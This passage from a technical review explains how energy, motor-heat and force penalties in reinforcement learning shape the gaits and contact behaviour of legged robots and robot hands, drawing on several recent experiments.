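The last row shows the result of penalising torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration separately. The policy with a power weight of 2 used 23% less power than this one, with nearly the same error. The single power penalty was also easier to tune, because the three separate penalties have different units. This is only one comparison, and better weights for the three penalties might have narrowed the gap.

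The penalties sometimes made Solo12 learn to stand still. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose from zero to one during training, so the robot learned to follow commands before the penalties reached full strength. Policies trained this way ended with a higher total reward than policies trained with full penalties from the start. Because the final reward was the same, the poor tracking without the gradual increase came from training getting stuck in a local optimum, not from the penalties making poor tracking optimal. Bjelonic and colleagues phase in their energy penalty for the same reason. *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* (2025) reports that robots trained with a large weight on energy use often ignore velocity commands or avoid moving at all.

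### What the formulas leave out

A motor draws power to do mechanical work, to overcome friction and to heat its own windings. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026) models the power of each joint in a humanoid's arm as

power = a·τω + b·τ² + c·|ω| + d·ω²

where a, b, c and d are constants for that joint. The first term is mechanical power, the second is heat in the windings, and the last two are friction. The common energy penalties include different parts of this sum:

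| Penalty | Motor holding still | Motor braking a joint |
|---|---|---|
| Σ τω | No penalty | Earns a reward |
| Σ \|τω\| | No penalty | Same penalty as driving the joint |
| Σ max(τω, 0) | No penalty | No penalty |
| Σ [max(τω, 0) + α·τ²] | Penalty for heat | Penalty for heat |

Fu and colleagues use the first formula, Liang and colleagues the second and Jia and colleagues the last. A policy can exploit the first by making joints work against each other. If one joint drives at 50 watts while another brakes at 50 watts, the sum is zero, but the battery still has to supply the first joint. Current quadrupeds typically waste braking energy, according to *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026). The electronics of the robot in *Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Lunar Gravity* (2025) cannot return any of it to the battery. Bjelonic and colleagues adjust their formula for each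 robot, crediting 30% of braking power on Tytan and none on ANYmal.

The first three formulas leave out heat in the motor windings, so a policy can lower the penalty by moving its joints more slowly while exerting the same torque. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) notes that mechanical power can underestimate battery current in such cases. *PhySA* (2026) reports a humanoid that used 43% less mechanical power than one trained with a baseline method. Its joints moved 35% more slowly, but their torque was 6% higher. Heat in the windings grows with the square of torque, so it would have risen by roughly 12%. On a robot that loses most of its energy as heat, such a change could improve the score without making the battery last longer.

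None of these formulas includes the computers, sensors and motor electronics. Bjelonic and colleagues estimated their share by measuring how fast the battery drained with the motor drives off, with the drives on but idle, and during walking. For the ANYmal D, the total cost of transport was 1.27, of which computers and sensors made up 0.50, the motor drives 0.24 and locomotion 0.53. Halving the energy for locomotion would reduce the total by only 21%.

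Leaving a constant power draw, such as that of the robot's computers, out of the energy formula doesn't change which gait uses the least energy at a fixed speed, but it does affect the choice of speed. A robot that walks more slowly runs its computers for longer per metre, so a formula that omits them underestimates the energy slow walking uses.

### Penalised energy and measured energy

Two recent experiments compared an energy formula with the power drawn from a real robot's battery, and their results look contradictory. Nai, You and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, started with a Go1 policy that could already walk and continued its training in two ways. One version penalised a formula for mechanical power and winding heat. The other penalised the battery current predicted by a neural network, which the researchers had trained on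 measurements from the robot. They tested 24 policies of each kind on the robot. These are the measured savings of the best ones, not counting the power drawn when the motors are idle:

| Speed | Formula | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% | 28.4% |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% | 24.2% |

Training with the learned prediction still saved about 20% when idle power was included. Among the policies trained with the formula, larger predicted savings generally went with smaller measured savings, and many of the policies used more power than the original. Missing heat can't explain this, because the formula included heat. The learned prediction also had errors that training might have exploited, so the researchers limited how far each round of training could move the policy from the one that had supplied the data.

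Jia and colleagues found much better agreement between penalty and battery power on a Unitree Go2. They compared two policies over 14 runs and calculated the penalty from the real robot's estimated torques and joint speeds. Across 104 short stretches of walking, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that agreement arises because penalty and power both rise with speed. But when the two policies walked at the same commanded speed, the one with the lower penalty still drew less power in 47 of 52 comparisons.

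Both results can be correct, because they come from testing the formula on different kinds of policy. At a commanded 1 m/s, one Go2 policy drew 459 watts and the other drew 249. A rough formula can detect a difference that large, and in four of the five cases where it failed, the policies were only 7 to 11 watts apart. Nai and colleagues tested policies that had already done best on the formula in simulation, so the policies' scores probably differed little. Selecting for a high score also favours policies whose energy use the formula underestimates. An energy formula is therefore more reliable for telling a wasteful gait from an economical one than for choosing between two economical gaits.

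The two Go2 policies were also trained with the same energy penalty at the same weight, but one drew 84% more power. They differed in their posture and tracking terms and in how hard the simulator pushed them, so the penalty alone does not determine how much energy a robot uses. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), humanoids with the same baseline energy penalty moved differently depending on whether training also rewarded imitation of recorded movements. With that reward, their ankles added energy late in each step, while without it they did almost no net work then.

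Longer tests show that the savings can be substantial. On a 400-metre running track, the ANYmal D trained by Bjelonic and colleagues covered 4.1 kilometres on one charge, compared with 2.6 kilometres for an older ANYmal C with an earlier policy. Cost of transport fell by 32%, from 1.86 to 1.27, and the new policy walked with straighter knees. However, the robot model and the simulator had changed along with the reward, and the weather was 16 °C cooler, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the energy penalty. *ECO* (2026) compares policies on a single robot, the small humanoid BRUCE. A policy trained with a limit on energy, instead of a penalty, used less than half the motor power of an ordinary PPO policy at a similar speed.

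### A goal of saving energy or a changed optimum?

In the Solo12 results, training produced policies that gave up more accuracy for less power as the penalty grew, as one would expect if the penalty changed which policy was optimal. To count as having learned a goal of saving energy, a policy would also have to act to save energy in situations it had not encountered in training.

The Go1's changes of gait are not evidence of this. Its policy receives the commanded speed as an input and was trained across a wide range of speeds, so it could have learned an economical gait for each one.

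Fu and colleagues tested the A1 in an unfamiliar situation by strapping a kilogram of water to it, twice the heaviest load in training. The robot kept the same walking and trotting gaits. But they did not measure its energy use with the extra load, and those gaits may still have used the least energy. The test therefore cannot distinguish a robot with a goal of saving energy from one that merely repeats a sturdy gait.

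Shafiee and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and trot at particular speeds, then changed the stride length by hand to make them go faster or slower. The cost of transport rose steeply away from the training speeds, but the policies had little room to save energy because the experiment fixed both the type of gait and the stride.

None of these studies weakened a robot's leg to see whether the policy would find a new economical gait. Such a test would also need a second policy, trained from scratch on the weakened robot, to show which gait is most economical after the change. The penalty made economical gaits optimal during training, and the robots kept using them afterwards, which is enough to explain the existing results.

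## Why does a heat penalty make a robot cautious while its motors are cool?

A robot can use little energy in total and still overheat one motor, which is enough to make many robots shut down. Researchers have therefore trained robots with penalties on motor heat. These robots can walk for much longer, but some also move cautiously when all their motors are cool. The penalty may apply to cool motors too, or habits learned with hot motors may carry over. It may also be hard to train a single network to produce both a bold gait and a cautious one.

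### How one motor stops the robot

Most of a motor's heat comes from the current in its windings and grows with the square of its torque. The motor loses heat to its surroundings, and loses it faster the hotter it gets:

C · dT/dt = heating − g · (T − T_air)

T is the motor's temperature, C is the energy needed to warm it by one degree, and g is the power it loses for each degree it is warmer than the air. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) estimates C and g for the Unitree Go2. Warming one of its motors by 1 °C takes 421 joules. A thigh or calf motor loses 0.18 watts per degree when the robot stands still, so at 65 °C in a 25 °C room it loses about 7 watts. Even with no current, it would cool by only about 1 °C a minute.

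The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with a version of the robot that has wheels for feet. Under the manufacturer's controller, the legs slowly spread apart as the robot rolled, which put increasing strain on the hip motors. At one metre per second, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot stopped. The researchers then trained a policy that periodically lifts the robot's feet so that the legs return to their original position. With this policy, the hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C.

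The new gait cut the average squared torque in the hips by 62%, but the other joints worked harder, so the total rose by 15%. A penalty on total squared torque would therefore have favoured the old gait, which overheated the motors.

Overheating can also cause a fall. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026), overheat protection stopped a running robot's motors after about 50 metres, and the robot fell over.

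### Why heat is hard to learn from

Training episodes for walking robots often last 20 seconds, and a motor's temperature barely changes in that time. An extra 10 watts of heat adds 200 joules over 20 seconds, which warms a Go2 motor by about half a degree. If the extra heating continued, the motor would eventually settle about 20 °C higher, according to Ségas and colleagues. A gait that will overheat the robot in ten minutes can therefore produce almost the same motor temperatures in training as one that never will. The algorithm learns from even shorter stretches in the set-up that Rudin and colleagues introduced, where each robot may contribute only half a second of experience to each policy update.

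Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty is called *credit assignment*. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on engine control, gives the effective horizon for credit assignment as 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. At fifty steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of two seconds. A ten-minute horizon would need a discount factor of about 0.99997, and the learning algorithm would then have to work out which of 30,000 actions made a motor overheat.

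When damage builds up slowly, a program can easily learn too little caution. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, trained a program to choose how hard a simulated bricklayer works over a 49-year career. Working harder earns more immediately but wears out the bricklayer's knees. The researchers fixed the mix of activities, so the program had to learn only the level of effort. In eight of ten training runs, it learned to start the career at maximum effort and then reduce it. It had settled on that starting level within the first 1% of training. The best plan, which the researchers calculated separately, was steady low effort throughout the career.

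To make the penalty for overheating more immediate, researchers can start many training episodes with hot motors and penalise the rate of heating, which responds to torque straight away. Either step can also make a robot cautious while its motors are cool. The rate penalty applies whenever a motor heats quickly, even if it is far from overheating, and a policy trained mostly with hot motors gets little practice with cool ones.

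### Robots that read their own temperature

Olaf, a Disney robot, has small neck motors that hold up a heavy head. Müller and colleagues tested it by having it look up and slowly turn its head from side to side. Without the heat penalty, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect it. With the penalty, the temperature rose much more slowly, and the head followed the intended movement almost as accurately. Near the 80 °C limit, the policy brought the head closer to horizontal, which reduced the torque needed over time. In an hour-long run, the motor settled at about 77 °C.

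Olaf's policy reduced torque well before the motor reached the limit, possibly because the researchers restricted the temperatures the policy receives to between 70 and 85 °C. The policy receives the same input for a motor at 40 °C as for one at 70 °C, so it cannot respond to the lower temperature by using more torque.

Qian and colleagues adapted the method for the A1 quadruped. They computed the motors' temperatures in simulation with a model from *Temperature Distribution Prediction of the Quadruped Robot*, which includes heat flowing between motors and from the on-board computer. Its largest error in tests was under 5 °C. The penalty, summed over the twelve motors, is

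penalty = 2 · Σ max(0, dT/dt − 0.35 · (60 − T_clip))

T_clip is the motor's temperature, except that anything below 55 °C counts as 55 and anything above 65 °C counts as 65. As with Olaf, the permitted heating rate shrinks to zero at the limit, which is 60 °C here.

Qian and colleagues simulated the policies trained with and without this penalty, adding a 4 kg load on one side of the body, to find out how the penalty extended the A1's walk from about seven minutes to more than 26. The robot trained with the penalty held its body higher, pitched it further and took more frequent steps. In this posture, the same joint torque produced more upward force, so the legs needed less torque to support the robot.

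Qian and colleagues say that keeping to such postures while its motors are cool hinders the robot on stairs and steep slopes. But they trained the policy only on nearly flat ground, so the heat penalty can't be the only cause of the robot's poor climbing.

### Does the penalty apply to cool motors?

The constants in the formula partly explain this caution. For any motor below 55 °C, the permitted heating rate is 0.35 × (60 − 55), or 1.75 °C per unit of time. The explanation depends on that unit, which the paper does not give.

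If the unit is a second, a cool motor cannot incur the penalty in practice. A motor heating at 1.75 °C a second would go from 25 to 60 °C in 20 seconds, whereas the A1 took minutes to overheat. Being cautious with a cool motor would then avoid no immediate penalty, so the habit must have spread from hot motors.

If the permitted heating rate is measured per minute, cool motors do incur the penalty. At that rate, a motor would warm by only about 12 °C in seven minutes. The knee motor that stopped the ordinary policy after seven minutes must have heated faster on average, unless it started within 12 °C of its shutdown temperature. A cool motor heating at 4 °C a minute would incur a penalty of 4.5 per step, while perfect tracking of the commanded horizontal velocity earns 1, so the robot would benefit from caution at any motor temperature.

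The unit of time is more likely to be the minute than the second. Qian and colleagues chose 0.35 so that a motor at 65 °C can avoid the penalty by receiving no current. To avoid it, the motor has to cool by at least 1.75 °C per unit of time. The Go2's motors cool by about 1 °C a minute at that temperature, and a motor would have to lose more than 700 watts to cool by 1.75 °C a second. Müller and colleagues used the same rule to choose Olaf's constant and got a similar number, 0.312, but Olaf's neck motor is small enough to heat up within seconds.

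If this inference is right, the reward favours some caution even when the motors are cool. Because an unloaded A1 rarely overheats, training added constant pushes and loads of up to 4 kg. Under those conditions, even a cool motor would often have heated faster than the formula permits, which made caution more likely.

The robot may also have learned caution while its motors were hot and carried it over to when they are cool. The paper's text gives the starting temperatures as 25 to 70 °C, while its table gives 35 to 70 °C. If the program draws each motor's temperature separately and evenly, only about one robot in 800 starts with all twelve motors below 55 °C under the narrower range, and about one in 130 under the wider range. Training would then rarely include a robot that has just been switched on, with every motor cool. If the program instead draws one temperature for the whole robot,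 more than half of the robots start cool, and this explanation is weaker.

### A second policy for hot motors

In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this excessive caution. They first trained a single policy to cross stairs, slopes and obstacles without a heat penalty, then continued training it with one. When this second stage took place on difficult terrain, the robot tracked its commanded velocity less and less well until it stood still.

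This robot had already learned to walk across the terrain when the heat penalty began. The penalty probably gave standing still a higher reward than the walking it knew. There may have been a cooler way to cross the terrain that would have earned even more, but small changes to the policy did not lead to it.

To get a policy that could at least walk, Wan and colleagues repeated the second stage on nearly flat ground. They then compared it with their solution, which uses two policies. The original walking policy stays fixed, and a *residual policy* adds corrections to its output:

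joint target = default position + original output + correction

Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures as input. A small penalty on the size of its corrections discourages changes that bring no benefit. When the motors are cool, the residual policy can get a high reward by making almost no corrections, which leaves the original gait in place.

The researchers tested how quickly simulated robots responded to sudden changes in the commanded velocity, with all motors at 30 °C or 58 °C. The single heat-trained policy responded slowly at both temperatures. With the residual policy, the robot responded about as fast at 30 °C as it did with the original policy and more slowly at 58 °C, so it was cautious only when the motors were hot, as the designers intended.

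They also sent robots across 6 metres of stairs or a 20-degree slope with a 3 kg load, and repeated each test 300 times:

| Policy | Motors start at 30 °C | Motors start at 58 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no heat penalty | Over 99% succeed | About 70% overheat |
| Single heat-trained policy | Falls or gets stuck on stairs, often drifts off course on slopes | Same problems, but average peak stays below 60 °C |
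| Original with residual policy | Nearly the same as the original | Under 10% overheat, but about 70% drift on stairs and 45% on slopes |

"Stuck" means the robot made no effective movement within 30 seconds. Wan and colleagues interpret the drifting in the last row as a way of limiting heat, since the robot turns away when a motor is about to exceed the threshold. This keeps the motors safe, but the robot no longer goes where its operator sent it. The residual policy made the robot bold again while its motors were cool, but it did not solve the problem of climbing stairs with hot motors.

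A real A1 robot carrying a 3 kg load attempted a 650-metre outdoor route with each of the three policies. With the original policy, a knee motor overheated in about five minutes, less than halfway along. With the single heat-trained policy, the robot walked with its body high even when its motors were cool, and it lost its balance going down stairs. With the residual policy, it finished in about 13 minutes.

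The paper has two errors that affect how to read these results. One is that it attributes the 70% overheating rate first to the original policy and later, in a comparison, to the single heat-trained policy. The first attribution is almost certainly correct, because the heat-trained policy kept its average peak temperature below the threshold.

The other error is in the penalty, which multiplies each motor's rate of heating by a factor that depends on its temperature. According to the description, the factor is almost zero for cool motors and rises steeply above about 50 °C. But the printed factor is exp(−min(0.35 · (60 − T), 0)), which equals 1 at every temperature up to 60 °C, so a cool motor would count as much as one at 59 °C. Replacing "min" with "max" gives a factor that fits the description: 0.00003 at 30 °C, 0.03 at 50 °C and 0.5 at 58 °C.

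The printed formula is probably a misprint, because the residual policy trained with this penalty made little difference at 30 °C. The outdoor test leaves some doubt, because the hottest motor stayed below 50 °C throughout. This suggests the residual policy was already limiting heat at temperatures where the penalty, as described, is slight, though the weather or the starting temperatures may also have helped keep the motor cool.

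### Penalising the final temperature

Ségas and colleagues argue that a penalty on the rate of heating depends on the motors' temperature at the start of the episode as well as on the quality of the gait. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly but hardly heats one already near its final temperature. They therefore penalise the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way.

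For a single motor, heat gained equals heat lost at the final temperature, so

T_final = T_air + heating ÷ g

The Go2's motors also warm each other and the body, so the training program solves thirteen such equations together, one for each motor and one for the body. It uses the squared torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second. The predicted temperature responds to a change of gait within one step cycle, although the real motor would take much longer to reach it.

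The program then rescales the twelve predictions so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and combines them with an average that gives most of the weight to the hottest motor:

penalty = 0.2 · (Σ x²⁰ / 12)^(1/20)

Here x is a motor's rescaled temperature. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 40 °C, the average in brackets is 0.88, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary average. The policy can lower the penalty by moving effort away from the hottest motor, as the foot-lifting gait of Matsuzawa and colleagues did.

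Moving air cools the motors, so the temperature prediction also depends on how fast the robot walks. Ségas and colleagues use the commanded speed because, with the measured speed, the robot could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded. That would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting its formula instead of doing what the designer intended.

Ségas and colleagues also added the penalty only after 5,000 training iterations, when the policy could already cross the training terrain. Adding the penalty late is not enough to prevent a robot from stopping, since Wan and colleagues also started with a robot that could walk, and it still stopped. The form and weight of the penalty matter too. When Ségas and colleagues raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, velocity errors grew on several kinds of terrain, while the hottest predicted temperature fell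 by only another 2 to 4 °C.

A real Go2 robot carrying a 5 kg load shut down after 19 minutes when it ran a policy trained without the heat penalty. With a policy trained with the penalty, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. It walked upright and drew 142 watts, whereas under the other policy it crouched and drew 244. The policy trained without the penalty had a slight advantage because it was tested in a cooler room. On a factory circuit with steep stairs and no load, the robot completed 47 laps on one battery with the policy trained with the penalty, but overheated after 25 laps with the other.

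The policy doesn't receive its motors' temperatures as input, so it walks economically whether they are hot or cool. In simulation, this increased the velocity error on stairs by 18–19%, or about 0.02–0.03 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. That small loss of accuracy is worthwhile for a robot that often carries loads over long distances, but a robot that works in short bursts would get no benefit from it.

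A simpler penalty might have achieved much of the improvement. Ségas and colleagues also trained policies with the strongest squared-torque penalty that still let them learn to walk on all the terrains. In simulation with a 5 kg load, the highest predicted final temperature was 131 °C for the ordinary policy, 80 °C with the torque penalty and 72 °C with the heat penalty. The torque penalty increased velocity errors on stairs about as much as the heat penalty did, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from lower torque. The endurance tests did not include the policy with the strong torque penalty, so they do not show how much of the gain requires a model of heat.

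### Reward, experience or network

Wan and colleagues attribute the caution partly to the network, arguing that one network cannot represent both agile walking and walking that limits heat because the two need such different actions. This claim is too strong, since the Go1 policy described in the previous section changed its gait with the commanded speed, so one network can switch between gaits in response to an input. But learning two styles at the same time can be hard even for a network that can represent both. Fu and colleagues' single A1 policy failed to learn three gaits at once, but managed all three after imitating separate specialist policies. Matsuzawa and colleagues' experience is consistent with this. They have yet to train one policy that both stays cool and climbs well, so they choose by hand which of two policies the robot uses on each stretch of a route.

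Staying cool and climbing may also conflict less than they seem to. The single policy of Ségas and colleagues climbed stairs with steps of nearly 20 centimetres and still kept the motors cool. The robots and penalties differ, so this does not prove that the A1 could have done the same, but it makes the network a less likely cause.

If Qian and colleagues' heating-rate constant is per minute, the reward is the best explanation for their robot's caution while its motors are cool. Their penalty would apply to a cool motor whenever it heated faster than 1.75 °C a minute, as a loaded A1's knee motor probably does. Holding the body high would then be part of the best policy under that reward, and more training would not remove it. A designer could make the robot bolder by raising the permitted heating rate at low temperatures.

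Caution that spread from hot motors is the more natural explanation for the slow responses that Wan and colleagues measured at 30 °C. If their program worked as described, a motor at that temperature incurred practically no penalty, so caution brought no benefit. But the evidence has gaps. Training started with motors between 35 and 70 °C, so 30 °C was slightly outside the range the robot had trained on. The single policy also spent its second training stage on nearly flat ground, which alone could have made it clumsy on stairs. A control policy with the same flat-ground training but no heat penalty would have separated the effect of the terrain from that of the penalty.

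To test whether caution earns more reward when the motors are cool, the researchers could run the cautious and ordinary policies on either robot at that temperature and add up the full training reward for each. If the ordinary policy scored higher, more practice with cool motors should help. If the cautious policy scored higher, the penalty itself would need to change. The same method can check for other side effects of a penalty.

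A designer can avoid the problem by handling heat outside the policy. After its fall, the humanoid in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* got a separate speed limiter. When the electronics driving any motor exceed 120 °C, the limiter gradually lowers the maximum speed towards two metres per second, and at 127 °C it commands a stop. It intervened in one of three races. The limiter has no effect below 120 °C, so it cannot make a cool robot cautious. But it also cannot train the robot to adopt a cooler posture, which accounted for much of the improvement in the A1 and the Go2. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a similar speed control to their heat-trained policy.

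## How do force penalties and sensor limits teach a robot to avoid contact?

Force penalties discourage robots from applying force, which most tasks for robot hands and arms require. A robot can often walk just as well with cooler motors, but it can't press a button without touching it. Engineers use force penalties to protect both robots and the objects they handle. In some experiments the penalties made robots gentle, and in others the robots stopped touching anything.

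### A hand that never touched the block

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest early case in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that is prone to wear because its motors pull on tendons. The hand had to press a block with a fingertip, using more than 5 newtons of force (about the weight of half a kilogram). Success earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode.

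The researchers penalised *impact*, which they defined as the rise in force from one time step to the next:

m = max(0, f_next − f_now)

Under this definition a steady push of 20 N has no impact, while a sudden jump from 0 to 20 N has a large one. The penalty for each fingertip was

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

A rise of half a newton adds a penalty of only 0.02, but above about 4 N the penalty is nearly 1 per newton.

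In simulation, agents trained on the task reward alone soon learned to press the block, and they hit it hard. Agents trained with both the reward and the penalty reliably learned to avoid the block and never completed the task. The same happened on the real hand, where the researchers trained each kind of agent three times for 25,000 steps.

The formula shows that staying clear was not the best policy. Suppose one fingertip raises its force evenly to 5 N, and ignore discounting:

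| Rise per step | Steps needed | Total penalty | Return with the reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 1 | 4.99 | −3.99 |
| 2.5 N | 2 | 3.66 | −2.66 |
| 1 N | 5 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 N | 10 | 0.24 | +0.76 |

The hand takes twenty steps a second, so the gentlest of these presses lasts half a second. It earns 0.76, while never touching the block earns zero, so avoiding contact was only a local optimum.

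### Why the agents got stuck

According to Huang and colleagues, the agents incurred penalties before they received any task reward. Early in training the hand moves roughly at random, so most of its contacts are abrupt. The learning algorithm trains one network to estimate the return that follows each action, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. After a few hard contacts, the estimates for moving towards the block are low, and the policy moves the fingers elsewhere. The agent then gets no more experience of contact that could correct the estimates.

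A second obstacle, suggested by the table, is that the agent has to find the task reward through a gentle press. If it happens to complete the task by hitting the block in one step, its return is about −4, which is worse than doing nothing.

This is learned avoidance, since the agents kept away from all contact although only hard contact carried a serious penalty. It may not amount to a learned goal of avoiding blocks, however. The policy's observation consisted of joint positions, joint speeds and touch. Without a camera, it had no way to locate the block except by feeling it, so it may simply have learned to keep the fingers in positions where they had met nothing. Moving the block into the path of the fingers would have helped to tell these apart, but the paper reports no such test. (Huang and colleagues call the penalty a "pain" signal, though it is only a term in the training reward.)

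### The fragile block

The researchers then made the block fragile. It broke if the impact exceeded 3 N, which ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success now earned 5. Agents trained on this task reward without an impact penalty also learned to avoid the block. They had broken it a few times by accident and came to treat any contact as a bad choice.

These rewards strongly favour trying. If every touch led either to success or to breakage, touching the block would be worthwhile once one attempt in eleven succeeded. The agents' early attempts evidently succeeded less often than that. Agents can therefore learn avoidance without an internal penalty signal.

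Huang and colleagues report that adding the impact penalty helped with the fragile block. The penalty for breakage is −0.5 however far the impact exceeds the breaking point, and a gentle touch that breaks nothing earns no reward until the task is complete. The impact penalty is graded, so a softer touch is at least penalized less than a harder one. The larger reward for success probably helped too.

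### Rewarding errors in predicting the penalty

To get the agent to touch the block, Huang and colleagues added a bonus for surprise. Five networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the agent earned more when the actual penalty was unlikely under their combined prediction. It received this bonus only when the penalty was not zero, so it had to touch something to earn it.

The agents trained with the bonus learned to press the ordinary block about as quickly as agents with no impact penalty, and they pressed it gently. They also learned to press the fragile block. On the real hand, they were the only agents with an impact penalty that learned the ordinary task. A more general bonus, for surprising hand movements or changes in touch, did not work. With that bonus, the simulated hand explored unusual finger positions but touched little.

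The researchers conclude that the agents needed curiosity about the penalty in particular. But their bonus also cancels part of the penalty. For each contact, the penalty and bonus together come to

a · surprise − (1 − a) · penalty

where a is close to 1 for mild penalties and close to 0 for severe ones. A gentle touch therefore loses almost none of its reward to the penalty, even after the networks have learned to predict it well. The bonus for general surprise left the whole penalty in place. None of the comparisons separates the two effects, so a weaker penalty on mild impacts may account for some of the improvement.

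### Pushing and inserting with a force penalty

Later experiments show that a force penalty can still allow contact. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a UR5e robot arm to push a wooden block to a target on a table. The robot received a reward of −1 at every step until the block was within 4 cm of the target. It lost another 0.2 whenever the force at its wrist reached 50 N, and gained 0.2 whenever its fingertips touched something.

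A step without contact thus earned −1, a step with ordinary contact earned −0.8, and a step with contact and excessive force earned −1, so pushing too hard was no worse than staying away. The training method also reused failed episodes by treating the block's final position as the target, so the agent could learn from accidental pushes long before it reached a real target.

In simulation, the version with both the force penalty and the touch bonus had the highest success rate, and the version with neither had the lowest. The bonus helped mostly at the start of training, and the penalty led to a higher success rate at the end. Force sensing also improved success on the real arm, though the researchers made only ten attempts with each version. The penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the robot also received the force and touch readings as observations, and the force reading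 directly corrected its movements. Any collision in the real tests also counted as a failure, which favours a robot trained to avoid large forces.

*FORGE* (2024) penalises only the force above a threshold:

penalty = β · max(0, force − threshold)

The policy receives the force threshold as an input, so an operator can set it for each task. For parts that need a firm push, the threshold must exceed the force that insertion normally takes. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) adopts this kind of penalty and adds an input that sets whether the policy prioritizes the commanded movement or yields to contact.

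*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) uses a similar penalty for a simulated arm that pushes a peg into a tilted hole. The force limit varied between 6.5 and 9 N in training. Two force penalties start at 80% and 90% of the limit and together reach 2 per step at the limit. The policy also loses up to 1 per step for being far from the goal, so hovering lowers its reward. Contact below 80% of the limit carries no force penalty, apart from a term that guides the speed of insertion.

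The trained policies inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts and did so within the force limit in 85.8%. Most failures therefore came from too much force rather than too little contact. A controller with fixed stiffness succeeded within the limit in 50.1% of attempts. When He and Deng lowered the limit to 5.5 N, outside the training range, the policies advanced more cautiously and usually still inserted the peg, but they never stayed within the limit.

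However, this robot had little opportunity to avoid contact. A scripted sequence moved the peg towards the hole, and the policy could slow the script to half speed but not stop it. He and Deng also did not train a policy without a force penalty. Their experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn insertion under such a penalty, but not that the penalty improved insertion.

### A fragile peg

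The closest modern counterpart to the fragile block is a peg that breaks at 10 N. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained a simulated Franka arm to insert this peg into a hole. Breaking the peg ends the episode, with no further penalty. The reward is *dense*, which means the robot earns something for each stage of progress: moving towards the hole, engaging with it and completing the insertion.

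A standard policy that commands only positions succeeded in 95.4% of attempts and broke the peg in 1.6%. The dense reward encouraged it to approach the hole before it had ever completed the task, an incentive that Huang and colleagues' agents lacked. But when Brown and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the error in the robot's estimate of the hole's position from 1 mm to 2.5 mm during training, some training runs produced overly conservative policies that performed poorly, a result they compare to that of Huang and colleagues. A robot with a worse estimate more often presses in the wrong place, so contact is less likely to lead to progress.

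They also found that some policies learned to avoid force control rather than contact itself. Their improved policies can choose, in each direction, whether to command a position or a force. Commanding a force while the peg is in the air is risky because nothing pushes back and the arm accelerates. Early in training the peg is usually in the air, so the policies learned to avoid force control and then hardly ever tried it during contact, where it would have helped. They fixed this by adding a training signal that taught the policy to select force control whenever the peg was touching something. Success rose from 82% to 97%, and the share of broken pegs fell from 8.2% to zero in 500 attempts.

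The policies with the extra signal applied more force on average, 2.7 N compared with 1.7 N for those without it. They touched the hole about three times as often and pressed steadily while searching for the right position. The policies without the signal broke more pegs despite their lower average force, so a penalty on average force would have favoured them.

### What made contact worthwhile

These experiments differ in how much force the robot can use without a penalty and in what leads it to make contact:

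| Study | Force that is penalised or ends the episode | What leads to contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ordinary block | Any sudden rise, mildly below 1 N | Only the reward for completing the task | No contact |
| Lin and colleagues | 50 N or more | Touch bonus and reused failures | Higher success than without sensing |
| Brown and colleagues | 10 N ends the episode | Reward for each stage of progress | 95% to 98% success |
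| He and Deng | Above 80% of the limit | Scripted approach, reward for progress, cost of hovering | 96.5% inserted |

A threshold lets the robot learn the task without a penalty as long as it keeps its forces below the limit. A dense reward makes contact worthwhile before the robot can finish the task. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The threshold alone is probably not enough to stop a robot from learning to avoid contact, since Huang and colleagues' agents avoided a block that they could have touched with up to 3 N without a penalty.

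Prioritizing the task early in training can also help. *Catch It All!* (2026) trains a robot arm and hand to catch thrown objects, and raises the penalties on their movements to twenty times the starting level during training. *ArtManip* (2026), which trains a hand to operate tools such as staplers and lighters, first prioritizes completing the task, then gradually strengthens the terms for steady handling and consistent contact. The same approach kept the Solo12 robot from learning to stand still under an energy penalty.

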